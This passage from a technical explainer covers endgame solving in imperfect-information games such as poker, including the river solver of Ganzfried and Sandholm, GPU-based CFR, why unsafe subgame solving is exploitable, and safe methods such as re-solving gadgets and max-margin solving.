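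A small game can also have many equilibria, as the river example does at *v* = ⅔. Ganzfried and Sandholm could find an equilibrium that avoids dominated strategies by solving two linear programs instead of one. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. In their early tests this seemed to help, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

### One hand, step by step

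The hand used earlier to time the lookups shows how much the range can change a hand's value. The program held the eight of diamonds and the ten of hearts, and the board was the jack of clubs, six of spades, two of clubs, king of diamonds and queen of clubs. The pot was $2,250, and each player had $18,875 left.

The program's hand ranked 296th from the bottom of the 1,081 possible hands, so it would beat about a quarter of random hands. Against the ranges from the blueprint, the same two cards had an equity of zero for the program but would have had 0.336 for the opponent. A grouping based on random hands would have used about a quarter for both players.

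For this pot and these stacks, the list of bets gave each player 196 betting sequences, so the budget of 10,000 allowed 51 groups per player (10,000 / 196). Many intervals were empty, which left 35 groups for the program and 38 for the opponent. The program's hand was in its lowest group, though the same two cards would have been in the opponent's ninth-lowest group. The grouping reduced the 1,070,190 possible deals to 1,330 pairs of groups.

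| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Compute the joint distribution over hands | 0.433 |
| Compute every hand's equity | 0.015 |
| Sort the hands into groups | 0.008 |
| Build the matrices for the linear program | 0.150 |
| Set up the linear program in Gurobi | 1.051 |
| Solve it | 5.328 |
| Total | 6.985 |

Solving the linear program took more than three quarters of the time, so a finer grouping or a longer list of bets would mainly have slowed that step.

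The opponent checked, which put the program in the position of Player 1 with a hand that could not win at showdown. It could check or choose among eight bets, from a tenth of the pot to all its chips. The solution was to check 74.2% of the time, bet two thirds of the pot 14.0% of the time, bet the pot 10.3% and bet twice the pot 1.4%. So it bluffed about a quarter of the time. In the simple example, too, Player 1 bluffs with only some of her weak hands when *v* is below ⅔.

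### Results against two strong programs

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the solver by adding it to a version of the program that won the 2014 computer poker competition. Ganzfried writes that a last-minute technical problem had kept endgame solving out of the competition version. They played the program with and without the solver against Hyperborean and Slumbot, the two strongest programs of the 2013 competition. With the solver, it won 87 ± 50 mbb/h more against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/h more against Slumbot (95% confidence intervals). Both gains are statistically significant, though the one against Slumbot only barely.

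These figures cover only the hands on which both versions reached the river. The two versions play identically before the river, so any difference on hands that end earlier is luck. Ganzfried and Sandholm played 600,000 hands against Hyperborean and 930,000 against Slumbot, and both versions reached the river on 173,568 and 318,700 of them, respectively. They could not have told the two versions apart by the usual method, which counts every hand.

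Dropping data in this way can bias a comparison. Suppose they had kept only the hands on which both versions reached the river after the same betting. If one betting sequence leads to 99% of river hands and another to 1%, both versions follow the common one 98.01% of the time and the rare one 0.01% of the time. The rare sequence would then make up about one in 9,800 of the hands kept, instead of one in 100, and even a large gain there would barely affect the results.

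Ganzfried and Sandholm avoid this by accepting any two river hands, whatever betting led to them. Both versions share the earlier strategy, so they reach each river situation with the same probability. In their proof, the betting in one version's hand is independent of the betting in the other's. The rare sequence therefore keeps its 1% weight in each version's average, and the difference between the averages is an unbiased estimate of what the solver adds.

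The proof assumes that the probabilities of the river situations add up to one, which is true only among hands that reach the river. The gains are therefore best read as gains per river hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm say that about a quarter of hands reach the river, so the gains over all hands are closer to 22 and 7 mbb/h.

The experiment also changed several things at once. The version without the solver used groups made in advance. On the river it always took the most probable action in its blueprint, because its designers had found that this made up for incomplete convergence. The version with the solver used range-based groups, an exact solution and the full mix of probabilities. The results show that the changes together helped against these two opponents, but not how much of the gain came from the ranges.

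Claudico, which lost its 2015 match by about 92 mbb/h, used the same kind of solver on the river. Doug Polk, one of its four opponents, played 20,000 hands against it and told Ganzfried afterwards that he thought the river play was the strongest part of the program.

### Faster solvers in 2026

Faster hardware and better methods have since reduced the need to group hands and restrict bets to a short list, but they do not make the ranges more accurate. A solver given *v* = 0.7 when the true value is 0.4 will recommend folding no matter how many iterations it runs.

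Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, solve river subgames without merging any hands that play differently. Their program runs CFR on five threads of a desktop-class machine. On a river game built from a tree with more than a billion positions, one iteration takes 47 milliseconds, compared with 160 on a single thread, so about 100 iterations fit into five seconds. On a smaller river game, its strategy is about one seventh as exploitable as the one that PokerRL, an efficient open-source solver, finds in the same time.

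Part of the program's speed comes from sorting the hands by strength before comparing them with the opponent's range. It can then go through them once, keeping a running total of how much of that range each hand beats. Comparing every hand with every other would take more than a million steps at each showdown.

The program uses stored sums to exclude opponent hands that share a card with the player's hand. For a hand with cards *x* and *y*, it takes the total weight of the opponent's range, subtracts the weight of all hands containing *x* and of all hands containing *y*, and adds back the weight of the hand *xy*, which it has subtracted twice. With equal weights on the river, this leaves 1,081 − 46 − 46 + 1 = 990 hands.

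Graphics processors were long a poor fit for CFR because it works through a game tree in many tiny steps. Kim and Sandholm's matrix version is much faster on big games. But on Kuhn poker, which has 58 positions, it was about 360 times slower than ordinary C++ code, because starting work on the graphics processor took longer than the work itself.

Only the numbers change from one iteration to the next, so *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) turns the game tree into flat lists once, processes each level in a single batch, and records the whole sequence so that the processor can replay it with one command. On a river game with 100 possible hands per player and two bet sizes, an iteration takes 0.21 milliseconds. A run of 1,000 iterations takes 0.315 seconds and leaves an exploitability of about 0.03% of the pot. Kim and Sandholm's method needs 9.7 seconds for 1,000 iterations on the same processor.

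They also tested a river subgame from Libratus, with full ranges and 36 million positions. Running 200 iterations took 3.2 seconds, and 1,000 took 13.9 seconds. A single-threaded CPU solver took 46 minutes to run 200. Exploitability fell from 77 chips after 200 iterations to 11 after 1,000, in a subgame worth about 544 chips to one of the players. Kim and Sandholm's method was slightly faster, taking 11.8 seconds for 1,000 iterations, since nearly all the positions are endings and the tree has few levels to batch.

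These times exclude reading the Libratus subgame and converting it into lists, which took about 290 seconds, far too long to do during a hand. However, the program can replace the ranges and payoffs without converting the tree again, and loading new ranges took about half a second. Solving the subgame 100 times this way took 27 minutes, and Li and Huang estimate that it would take more than eight hours if the program rebuilt the game each time. A poker program could therefore prepare trees for common pot and stack sizes before a match, as Ganzfried and Sandholm did with their lists of bets, and add the ranges when a hand reaches the river.

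## Why the solution can be exploited even when the distributions are right

A program that solves an endgame from a computed distribution can go wrong in two ways. With a *wrong belief*, the distribution over the opponent's hands is off because she did not play the earlier rounds as the blueprint assumes. The player in the river example who took *v* for 0.7 when it was 0.4 made this mistake. With a *fixed belief*, the distribution may match the opponent's play exactly, but the solver looks for the best play against that distribution alone, as if she could not have arrived with any other. If she finds out what the program does in the endgame, she can change her play in the earlier rounds and arrive with a different distribution of hands.

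### Coin Toss with a poor blueprint

In Coin Toss, Player 1 sees the coin and either sells it or plays on and lets Player 2 guess how it landed. Selling earns Player 1 $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. Brown and Sandholm start from a deliberately poor blueprint. Player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter, which costs him a dollar either way.

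Suppose Player 1 plays on, and a program playing as Player 2 solves the guessing stage again. The probability that the coin shows heads and she plays on is ½ × ¾ = 0.375. The probability that it shows tails and she plays on is ½ × ½ = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given that she played on is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. Guessing heads then earns 20 cents on average and guessing tails loses 20 cents, so the program always guesses heads.

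The table compares this answer with the blueprint and with the equilibrium strategy. All amounts are Player 1's average winnings in dollars.

| Player 2's strategy | Playing on with heads | Playing on with tails | Whole game, if Player 1 follows the blueprint | Whole game, if she plays a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Always guess heads | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.75 |
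| Guess heads 25% of the time | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If Player 1 follows the blueprint, Player 2 does best by always guessing heads, which earns him 19 cents a game. But if she switches to her best response, selling with heads and playing on with tails, she averages 75 cents a game. The probability that the coin shows heads when he guesses is then zero, not the 0.6 computed from the blueprint. Player 2 would have lost only 50 cents a game to a best response if he had kept to the blueprint, so solving the subgame exactly, with no abstraction, has made him easier to beat.

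He cannot tell if the opponent has used a different strategy because, as *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* points out, the game looks exactly the same to him. He learns only that she has played on.

### Why the safe guess is one quarter

Player 2's equilibrium guess depends on what Player 1 could get by selling. Suppose selling earns her *s* with heads and −*s* with tails, where *s* is 0.5 in the original game, and let *h* again be the probability that Player 2 guesses heads. Playing on is worth 1 − 2*h* with heads and 2*h* − 1 with tails. With heads, it beats selling when *h* is below (1 − *s*)/2, and with tails, when *h* is above that value. So unless *h* is exactly (1 − *s*)/2, Player 1 can gain by playing on with one side of the coin and selling with the other.

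For *s* = 0.5, this gives 0.25 again. If the sale earned 20 cents instead of 50, the result would be 0.4, and if it earned nothing, the result would be 0.5. But *s* does not appear in the guessing stage, so a solver given only that stage and a belief of 0.6 receives the same input for every sale price and must return the same answer.

Beliefs computed from a better blueprint would still not show what the sale earns. Player 2 will mix his guesses only if heads and tails are equally likely, so in equilibrium Player 1 plays on equally often with both, and the correct belief is ½ whatever the sale earns. At that belief, guessing heads, guessing tails, and any mixture of the two all earn zero on average. Always guessing heads is therefore a solution of the subgame, yet it loses an average of 75 cents a game to a best response, because the solver holds the belief fixed while Player 1 can change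 how often he plays on with each side.

### Rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies

Ganzfried and Sandholm prove in their Proposition 1 that endgame solving can fail to produce an equilibrium even in a game with a unique equilibrium and a single endgame. Their proof uses rock-paper-scissors, with Player 1 choosing first and hiding her choice. If the blueprint has her mix the three throws equally, as in equilibrium, Player 2's belief about her choice is exactly right. Every throw breaks even against that mix, so all of his strategies are optimal in the endgame, and the solver may return "always rock".

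Burch and colleagues use the same game and compare Player 1's counterfactual values, one for each throw she may have hidden. Against the equilibrium reply, rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0 to her. If Player 2 always plays rock, they are worth 0, 1 and −1. With weights of a third each, the values average to zero in both cases, so solving the endgame can produce either reply. But Player 1 can change those weights, and if Player 2 always plays rock, she can win every game by always throwing paper.

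In this example, the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, Bayes' rule gives the true distribution, and the solver finds an exact optimum, so more computing power would not remove the problem.

A biased form of matching pennies from Kubicek and colleagues shows that the tie does not depend on the symmetry of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent hides heads or tails, and the program then tries to match her. Matching heads earns it 1, matching tails earns it 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. In equilibrium both players choose heads two thirds of the time. If the program believes that she hid heads with probability *p*, choosing heads earns it *p* on average and choosing tails earns 2(1 − *p*). It should always choose heads when *p* is above ⅔ and always tails when *p* is below ⅔. When *p* is exactly ⅔, as in equilibrium, every reply earns ⅔ on average.

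Only one of those replies is safe, which is to choose heads twice as often as tails. This guarantees the program ⅔. If the program always chooses the same side, the opponent can hide the other every time and the program earns nothing.

In the river example, the calling player also had a range of equally good replies at *v* = ⅔, but that was harmless as long as the deck alone determined how often the bettor held a strong hand. Here the ⅔ results from the opponent's own earlier choices, which she can change.

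A program's choice among tied replies depends on details of its solver. CFR changes its mix of actions only when some action does better than the current mix. In an exact tie none does, so it keeps the mix it started with. If it starts from an even mix, it happens to play rock-paper-scissors perfectly. In biased matching pennies, an even mix earns only ½ against an opponent who always hides heads, ⅙ less than it should. The simplex method, common in linear-programming solvers, returns a corner of the set of solutions, which in these games means always playing one action.

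### Beliefs that are almost right

A blueprint from CFR will rarely give an exact tie, but a near tie is no safer. Brown and colleagues return to their rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors and suppose that a long CFR run ends at 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors for the first player, instead of exactly 40%, 40% and 20%. Against those numbers, rock and paper each earn the second player 0.0001 per game and scissors loses 0.0004, so the solver may return "always paper". That strategy gains only 0.0001 per game against the blueprint, but it loses 2 per game to an opponent who knows to throw scissors.

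In the river example, a small misjudgment of *v* near ⅔ caused only a small loss, but that calculation held the true *v* fixed. Once the opponent can change it in response, the size of the original error is almost no help in predicting the size of the loss.

Running the solver for longer can make the strategy more exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues took blueprints for rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies that were very close to equilibrium. They solved the second player's decision with a learning method that changes the strategy in small steps. When nothing kept the strategy near the blueprint, it gradually approached a best response to the belief, which an opponent can exploit. If the blueprint plays paper slightly too often, the best response is to always play scissors, which loses to rock.

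### What the solver holds fixed

In all of these games, the solver replaces the opponent's earlier decisions with a chance move, which cannot respond to the player's strategy. But an opponent who notices that the player calls too often will reach the river with fewer bluffs.

The difference is easy to write down. Suppose the opponent may be in any of several hidden states *i*, such as a hand or a hidden throw. Let *r̄ᵢ* be the weight that the blueprint gives to state *i*, and *Vᵢ*(σ) what she can earn from there if the program plays σ in the endgame. The solver looks for

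min over σ of Σ *r̄ᵢ* *Vᵢ*(σ).

To be safe in the full game, the program needs

min over σ of [ max over *r* of Σ *rᵢ* *Vᵢ*(σ) ],

where *r* runs over all the weights she could produce by playing differently earlier on. (If she can also leave the endgame, as in Coin Toss, her earnings elsewhere belong inside the maximum, which is how the sale price comes in.) When the blueprint is an equilibrium and play can reach the endgame under it, the safe σ is always among the solutions of the first problem. But the first problem may have other solutions too, and they can do much worse in the second.

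*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) compares two strategies. The first leaves the opponent with values of 1 and −1 in her two possible states, and the second with −1 and 2. A program needs to weight the states to decide which strategy is better. If the states are equally likely, the first strategy gives her 0 on average and the second gives her 0.5, so the program should use the first. If she is in the first state 80% of the time, the averages are 0.6 and −0.4, and the second strategy looks better. But if the program used the second strategy, an opponent who could choose her state would choose the one worth 2.

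The same work notes two situations in which the problem cannot arise. In one, the public state leaves only one possible state for the opponent, so there are no probabilities to assign. In the other, the opponent has made no decisions before the subgame, so chance alone determined the distribution over her states. This is the case at the first decision of a poker hand, when the cards have been dealt but no one has acted.

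The program can, however, safely treat its own reach probabilities as given, because it has the strategy that produced its range, at least if it has followed its blueprint.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, describe the mechanism from the second player's side. If earlier players had to announce their strategies, a later player could "slack off" at no cost, since the earlier ones could no longer change course to punish him. In rock-paper-scissors he could throw anything at all. Sokota and colleagues prove that a strategy which is optimal under such announcements can be as exploitable as any strategy in the original game. (Their remedy, a small penalty that leaves every subgame with exactly one solution, removes the ties.)

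A match lasts thousands of hands, so an opponent can learn from the early ones how the program behaves on the river, even though within a single hand she does not know its strategy and cannot replay the earlier rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2017) say in their *Science* article on Libratus that an opponent can exploit the assumption that she follows the blueprint simply by switching to another strategy, and that this is why researchers call the method *unsafe* solving.

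### Several endgames at once

Ganzfried and Sandholm also mention a problem they consider more obvious. A game may have many equilibria, and a program that solves each endgame separately may combine parts of different equilibria that do not balance each other.

Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) give a small example, Coordinated Matching Pennies, in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then publicly picks one of two situations with equal probability, and the second player, knowing which, chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise.

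If the second player chooses heads with probability *p* in one situation and *q* in the other, the first player earns *p* + *q* − 1 by always choosing heads and 1 − *p* − *q* by always choosing tails. The second player is therefore safe exactly when *p* + *q* = 1. Choosing heads in the first situation and tails in the second is an equilibrium strategy, and so is the reverse. A program that solves the two situations separately could choose heads in both, taking each choice from a different equilibrium. It would then lose every game to an opponent who always chooses heads.

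Remembering earlier answers does not fully solve this problem. Šustr and colleagues describe a program that plays heads in the first situation it meets, stores that answer, and from then on plays tails in the other situation. The resulting strategy is always unexploitable. But the program plays heads in its first game whichever situation comes up, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win that game.

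### When the endgame itself punishes mistakes

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because the first player has no move left in the endgame. If the second player always throws rock, the first player can punish this only by changing her own throw, which comes before the endgame. Ganzfried and Sandholm note that at the opposite extreme, the endgame is the whole game, and solving it gives an exact equilibrium.

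They also give an intermediate example, in which player 1 openly chooses one of many actions, each leading to a different game with hidden information. The program can wait to see which game she chooses, solve only that one and still be unexploitable. This helps when there are too many games to solve in advance. It works because her choice is public, so the program doesn't have to guess at any earlier hidden decision.

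Their Proposition 2 covers the cases between the extremes. It assumes a fixed trunk strategy *t* for which every endgame strategy that is exploitable by more than ε in the full game is also exploitable by more than δ within the endgame. If a solver finds an endgame solution in which neither player can gain more than δ by deviating, that solution and *t* together form an ε-equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise the combined strategy would be exploitable by more than ε in the full game, so the solution would be exploitable by more than δ within the endgame, which contradicts the bound on what either player can gain.

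The more the opponent can punish a mistake inside the endgame, the less harm comes from treating her earlier play as fixed. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest comparing games by the smallest ε that works for a given δ. In their game with a public first choice, this ε equals δ. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1 even when δ is zero, because always throwing rock solves the endgame exactly but loses every game to an opponent who always throws paper. Coin Toss has the same problem. At a belief of 0.6, the safe strategy of guessing heads a quarter of the time loses 10 cents on average in the guessing stage, while always guessing heads earns 20, so the safe strategy is 30 cents worse when measured within the endgame.

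In the river example, how exploitable the solution is depends on where the endgame begins. When *v* = 0.4 and Player 1 bluffs at the equilibrium rate, calling and folding earn the same after she bets. If the program starts solving only at that point, the solver may return "always fold", which loses to a bettor who bluffs with everything. If it starts at the beginning of the river, her decision to bluff is part of the endgame. Always folding is then no longer a solution, because she could respond by bluffing more, and the solver has to call half the time. However, how often she reaches the river with a strong hand is still fixed, because it depends on earlier rounds.

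Ganzfried and Sandholm call the proposition "admittedly somewhat trivial", and its condition already assumes most of the conclusion. Checking the condition would require knowing the full-game exploitability of every strategy that does well in the endgame. This is infeasible in no-limit hold'em because, as Brown and Sandholm note in the Libratus article, a program cannot go through the whole game tree even once. Ganzfried and Sandholm leave open whether any form of poker meets the condition with a small ε.

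## Solving without assuming how the opponent arrived

Unsafe solving weights each deal by its probability, given the chance of the cards being dealt, the program's own play and an assumption about how the opponent played. Safe methods drop that assumption. Instead, for each hand the opponent may hold, they record how much she could earn from this point on if the program kept to its blueprint.

Let *i* again stand for a hand or other hidden state, and *Vᵢ*(σ) for what she can earn from there if the program plays σ. Let *wᵢ* be what she could earn from there against the blueprint. The program looks for a σ with

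*Vᵢ*(σ) ≤ *wᵢ* for every *i*.

The constraints *Vᵢ*(σ) ≤ *wᵢ* do not depend on the opponent's reach probabilities. If she arrives with weights *rᵢ*, she earns at most Σ *rᵢ* *Vᵢ*(σ), which cannot exceed Σ *rᵢ* *wᵢ*. This holds for any weights she could produce, so changing her play in the earlier rounds cannot gain her more than it would have gained against the blueprint.

### The re-solving gadget

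Burch and colleagues turned these conditions into a game that an ordinary solver can handle, the *re-solving gadget*. The program builds it as follows:

1. For each hand the opponent may hold at the start of the subgame, compute the most she can earn with it against the blueprint. This is her blueprint value for that hand.
2. Add a chance move that picks the starting position. The weight of a deal is chance's factor times the program's own reach probability for its hand.
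3. Show the opponent her own hand and let her choose. She can end the game and collect her blueprint value for that hand, or she can enter the subgame.
4. If she enters, play continues under the normal rules. Solve the whole construction, keep the program's strategy for the subgame, and throw away the opponent's.

On the river, this adds only 1,081 decisions, one for each hand the opponent may hold.

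In Coin Toss, Player 2 has done nothing before he guesses and has no hidden information, so only chance's factor remains and the gadget starts with heads and tails equally likely. Unsafe solving gave heads a probability of 0.6. Against the blueprint, playing on earns Player 1 nothing with heads and 50 cents with tails, so the gadget offers her those amounts for staying out. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability *h*, entering earns her 1 − 2*h* with heads, which is no better than staying out if *h* is at least ½. With tails it earns her 2*h* − 1, which is no better if *h* is at most ¾. Any *h* from ½ to ¾ therefore solves the gadget. Always guessing heads does not solve it, because she would enter with tails and make a dollar instead of 50 cents.

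The same test determines the second player's strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If he throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the first player earns on average *s* − *p* with rock, *r* − *s* with paper and *p* − *r* with scissors. Her blueprint values are all zero, so none of these payoffs may be positive. They add up to zero, so each must be zero, which means *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3.

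### Why no hand can gain

The opponent can guarantee herself her blueprint values in the gadget by staying out. The program can hold her to those values by playing its blueprint in the subgame, since entering then earns her no more than staying out. So the gadget is worth exactly her blueprint values. In any solution, then, entering cannot earn her more than staying out with any hand that can occur. If it did, she would enter with that hand and earn more than the gadget is worth.

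The safety theorem extends this result to the whole game. If no hand is worth more to a best-responding opponent at the start of the subgame than it was under the blueprint, the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Burch and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the subgame. At the opponent's last decision before it, the value of each action is an average of the values that follow, weighted by the probabilities of chance events and of the program's actions. The program's play there has not changed, so these weights are the same. If none of the values that follow has risen, the value of her best action has not risen either, and the same argument applies to the decision before that.

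In practice, neither the stored values nor the solution is exact. Let ε_S be the most by which a stored value falls short of what a best response would earn with that hand, ε_R the exploitability of the new strategy inside the gadget, and *n* the number of hands the opponent may hold. Burch and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the whole strategy rises by at most

(*n* − 1) ε_S + ε_R.

In the worst case, the solution lowers the opponent's value by ε_S with every hand but one and raises it by the total, (*n* − 1)ε_S, with the last, and she then reaches the endgame with only that hand. On the river, *n* − 1 is 1,080. The bound is smaller than this factor suggests, because these values are already multiplied by the small probability that chance deals her the hand.

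The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and they can rule out good changes. In the river example, the pot is 1 and the bettor's hand is either unbeatable or worthless. Suppose the program is the caller and its blueprint calls 30% of the time. A strong hand then earns the bettor 1.3 and a bluff earns her 0.4. Calling more often would raise what strong hands earn, and calling less often would raise what bluffs earn, so only calling 30% of the time passes the test. But if the deck alone made 40% of her hands strong, calling half the time would cut her average from 0.76 to 0.60. The gadget rules out this improvement because it allows for a bettor who arrives with strong hands more often.

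Burch and colleagues designed the gadget mainly to save memory. A program can throw away its strategy for a subgame, keep one value for each opposing hand, and build an equally safe strategy when play reaches that subgame. Their solving method, CFR-D, stores only the trunk and these values. By their estimate, it could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, while the complete strategy takes more than 200 terabytes. The drawback is time, since getting within ε of equilibrium takes work proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² iterations for ordinary CFR.

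### Max-margin solving

A method meant for rebuilding a strategy won't necessarily improve it. In Coin Toss, the blueprint is itself a solution to the re-solving gadget, even though it has Player 2 needlessly forfeit a dollar a quarter of the time.

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed max-margin solving, which makes the *subgame margin* as large as possible. For each hand the opponent could hold, the difference between her blueprint value and what she can earn against the new strategy is calculated, and the margin is the smallest of these differences. Re-solving only keeps the margin from being negative.

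The difference is 0 − (1 − 2*h*) = 2*h* − 1 with heads and 0.5 − (2*h* − 1) = 1.5 − 2*h* with tails. Raising *h* increases the first and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *h* = ⅝. Both are then 25 cents, and forfeiting would only reduce them.

Moravcik and colleagues prove that if a best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls at least in proportion to the margin. Here Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, so she reaches the subgame half the time. The guaranteed reduction is therefore at least half the 25-cent margin, or 12.5 cents. Exploitability falls by exactly that amount, from 50 cents to 37.5.

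CFR does not maximize the smallest difference by itself, so the method needs a different gadget. The opponent first chooses her starting hand, and chance then picks the program's hand. The gadget subtracts her blueprint value for the chosen hand from every payoff, so she would earn zero with any hand against the blueprint. She picks the hand that loses the least relative to the blueprint, and the program's best strategy makes that loss as large as possible.

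A larger margin is not always better. In Coin Toss, *h* = ½ also solves the re-solving gadget, and its exploitability is only 25 cents.

### Gifts

Neither gadget accounts for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. A player who sees heads can sell the coin for 50 cents, while playing on against the blueprint earns her nothing. If she arrives with heads, she has given up 50 cents, which Brown and Sandholm call a *gift*. Without knowing whether she has heads, the program can let a player with heads earn up to 50 cents in the guessing stage, because she would still do no better than by selling.

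*Reach solving* adds the gift to what the gadget pays her for staying out. With heads, that amount rises from zero to 50 cents. With tails, it stays at 50 cents because playing on was already her best choice, so there is no gift to add. Player 2 may now guess heads anywhere from ¼ to ¾ of the time, a range that now includes the equilibrium strategy of ¼. Maximizing the smaller margin gives *h* = ½, which lowers exploitability to 25 cents. The method does not choose ¼ because it still measures improvement from the blueprint, which let tails earn 50 cents.

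In poker, an opponent's bad call can create a gift. Suppose that calling a bet on the turn with a pair of threes would lose her $300 more on average than folding. The program can then let threes do up to $300 better on the river without making the call profitable, which lets it defend harder against her other hands.

The program cannot use the same gift twice. Brown and Sandholm show this with a version of Coin Toss in which, after Player 1 plays on, a public coin flip determines which of two identical guessing stages the players enter. Under the blueprint, Player 2 guesses heads half the time in both stages, so Player 1 earns zero by playing on with heads, and the gift is again 50 cents.

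If the program re-solves only the first stage, it can always guess tails there. When player 1 plays on with heads, she then earns a dollar in that stage and nothing in the other, an average of 50 cents. Playing on with tails averages −50 cents. Each average equals what she would get by selling with the same side of the coin, so the program's exploitability is zero. But if the program applies the same reasoning to the second stage and always guesses tails there too, she earns a dollar whenever she plays on with heads. By doing that and selling with tails, she averages 25 cents, as much as she could win against the blueprint.

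A program that solves whichever subgame comes up is in effect solving all of them, so it has to divide the gift among them. The increases allowed in the subgames, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that subgame, must not add up to more than the original gift. Here an increase of 50 cents in each stage is safe, and so is a dollar in one and nothing in the other. Jackson's 2014 algorithm also took account of the cost of reaching a subgame. But Brown and Sandholm point out in *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that such methods are correct in theory only when a program applies them to a single endgame.

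Dividing the gift is wasteful when there are many subgames, because many of them don't use their share while others could use more. In hold'em, a gift from the first betting round must be divided among 1,755 flops, even when flops that differ only by a swap of suits are counted as one.

A gift may also turn out smaller than the blueprint suggests. If selling led to another hidden-information subgame, the program would re-solve that one too, and selling with heads might then earn only 25 cents. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on the gift that counts only alternatives that end the game at once, such as folding, because the program cannot change their payoffs. If selling ends Coin Toss immediately, the bound is the full 50 cents. If it leads to another subgame, the bound is zero, and the method gives the same answer as max-margin solving. The method is safe without a bound this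 strict, but it then no longer guarantees a larger reduction in exploitability.

### Estimated payoffs

All these methods use the blueprint's values as their standard, so a poor blueprint sets a low standard. In Coin Toss, such a blueprint lets Player 1 earn 50 cents by playing on with tails, though correct play would limit her to −50 cents.

Brown and Sandholm therefore also tried offering the opponent an estimate of what she would earn if both players played well. In Coin Toss, the correct amounts are 50 cents with heads and −50 cents with tails. The first amount means Player 2 must guess heads at least ¼ of the time, and the second means he must guess heads at most ¼ of the time, so he guesses heads exactly ¼ of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy.

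The table compares the methods in Coin Toss, with exploitability in dollars per game.

| Method | Offered with heads | Offered with tails | Player 2 guesses heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | – | – | 100% | 0.75 |
| Re-solving, without forfeits | 0 | 0.50 | 50% to 75% | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Max-margin | 0 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
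| Max-margin with exact estimates | 0.50 | −0.50 | 25% | 0 |

However, the new strategy may now be more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm replace the safety theorem with a bound that depends on how accurate the estimates are. The bound compares max-margin solving with the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If every estimate is within Δ of the opponent's true value against that strategy, max-margin solving is at most 2Δ more exploitable. For example, if the estimates in Coin Toss were 70 cents for heads and −70 cents for tails, each wrong by 20 cents, max-margin solving would return *h* = 0.15. This is 10 cents more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy, while the bound allows up to 40 cents.

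The method depends on values being easier to estimate than strategies. Brown and Sandholm give an example from a simplified hold'em that ends after the flop betting. With correct play, the second player wins about 37 mbb/h. Solving an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game gave an estimate of 35, even though an opponent could beat the resulting strategy for the first player by 112 mbb/h. However, these are values for the whole game, and the method needs an estimate for every hand in every subgame.

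A program that treats uncertain estimates as exact can make poor choices. Brown and Sandholm describe a subgame in which the opponent has two possible hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy limits the first hand to 0.99 and the second to 9.99. Another allows the first hand 1.01 but limits the second to 0. The methods above choose the first strategy, because the other lets the first hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. If the estimates might easily be wrong by 1, the second strategy is clearly better.

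Their remedy, *distributional alternative payoffs*, randomizes the amount the opponent receives for staying out. She sees the amount before she decides, but the program does not. Suppose the amounts are normally distributed around 1 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Against the first strategy, the option to enter is worth about 0.39 to her with each hand, or 0.79 in total. Against the second, it is worth about 0.40 with the first hand and almost nothing with the second, so the solver chooses the second strategy.

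The spread of the payoffs determines what the program protects against. With a narrow spread, the method works like re-solving. With a very wide one, it maximizes the sum of the margins, weighted by chance and the program's own play, even if some margins are negative. This is the same as solving on the belief that the opponent plays to reach the subgame equally often with every hand. In Coin Toss, that belief would be ½, at which every guess does equally well, so a very wide spread brings back the problem that the gadgets were meant to solve.

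### The program's own range

Bayes' rule is still necessary for the program's own hands. The gadget keeps the reach probability of each of these hands but replaces the opponent's reach probabilities with a value for each of her hands. Her range is then part of the solution, which gives the probability that she enters the endgame with each hand.

The program must give the solver every hand it could have held, not just the one it has. Suppose it is the bettor in the river example, strong hands make up 40% of its range, and it is holding one. If the solver received only that hand, the opponent in the solution would know what she was facing and fold to every bet, so the program would win only the pot. With the full range, she calls half the time and the strong hand earns 1.5 pots. The solver has to work out the bluffs even when the program holds a strong hand, because she would not call without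 them.

The opponent's values also depend on this range, because her value for each hand is an average over the program's possible hands. A mistaken range therefore affects both the weights in the gadget and the payoffs available to her in it, so the safety guarantee holds only if the program played the earlier rounds with the strategy used to compute the range.

### The same idea in repeated games

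Game theorists studied this problem long before it came up in poker programs. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied games in which chance picks a state once, only one player learns it, and the two then play the same game repeatedly with payoffs that depend on the state. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) contrasts their model with one in which the state can change between rounds. In both models, the informed player must weigh the benefit of using her information against the disadvantage of revealing it through her actions.

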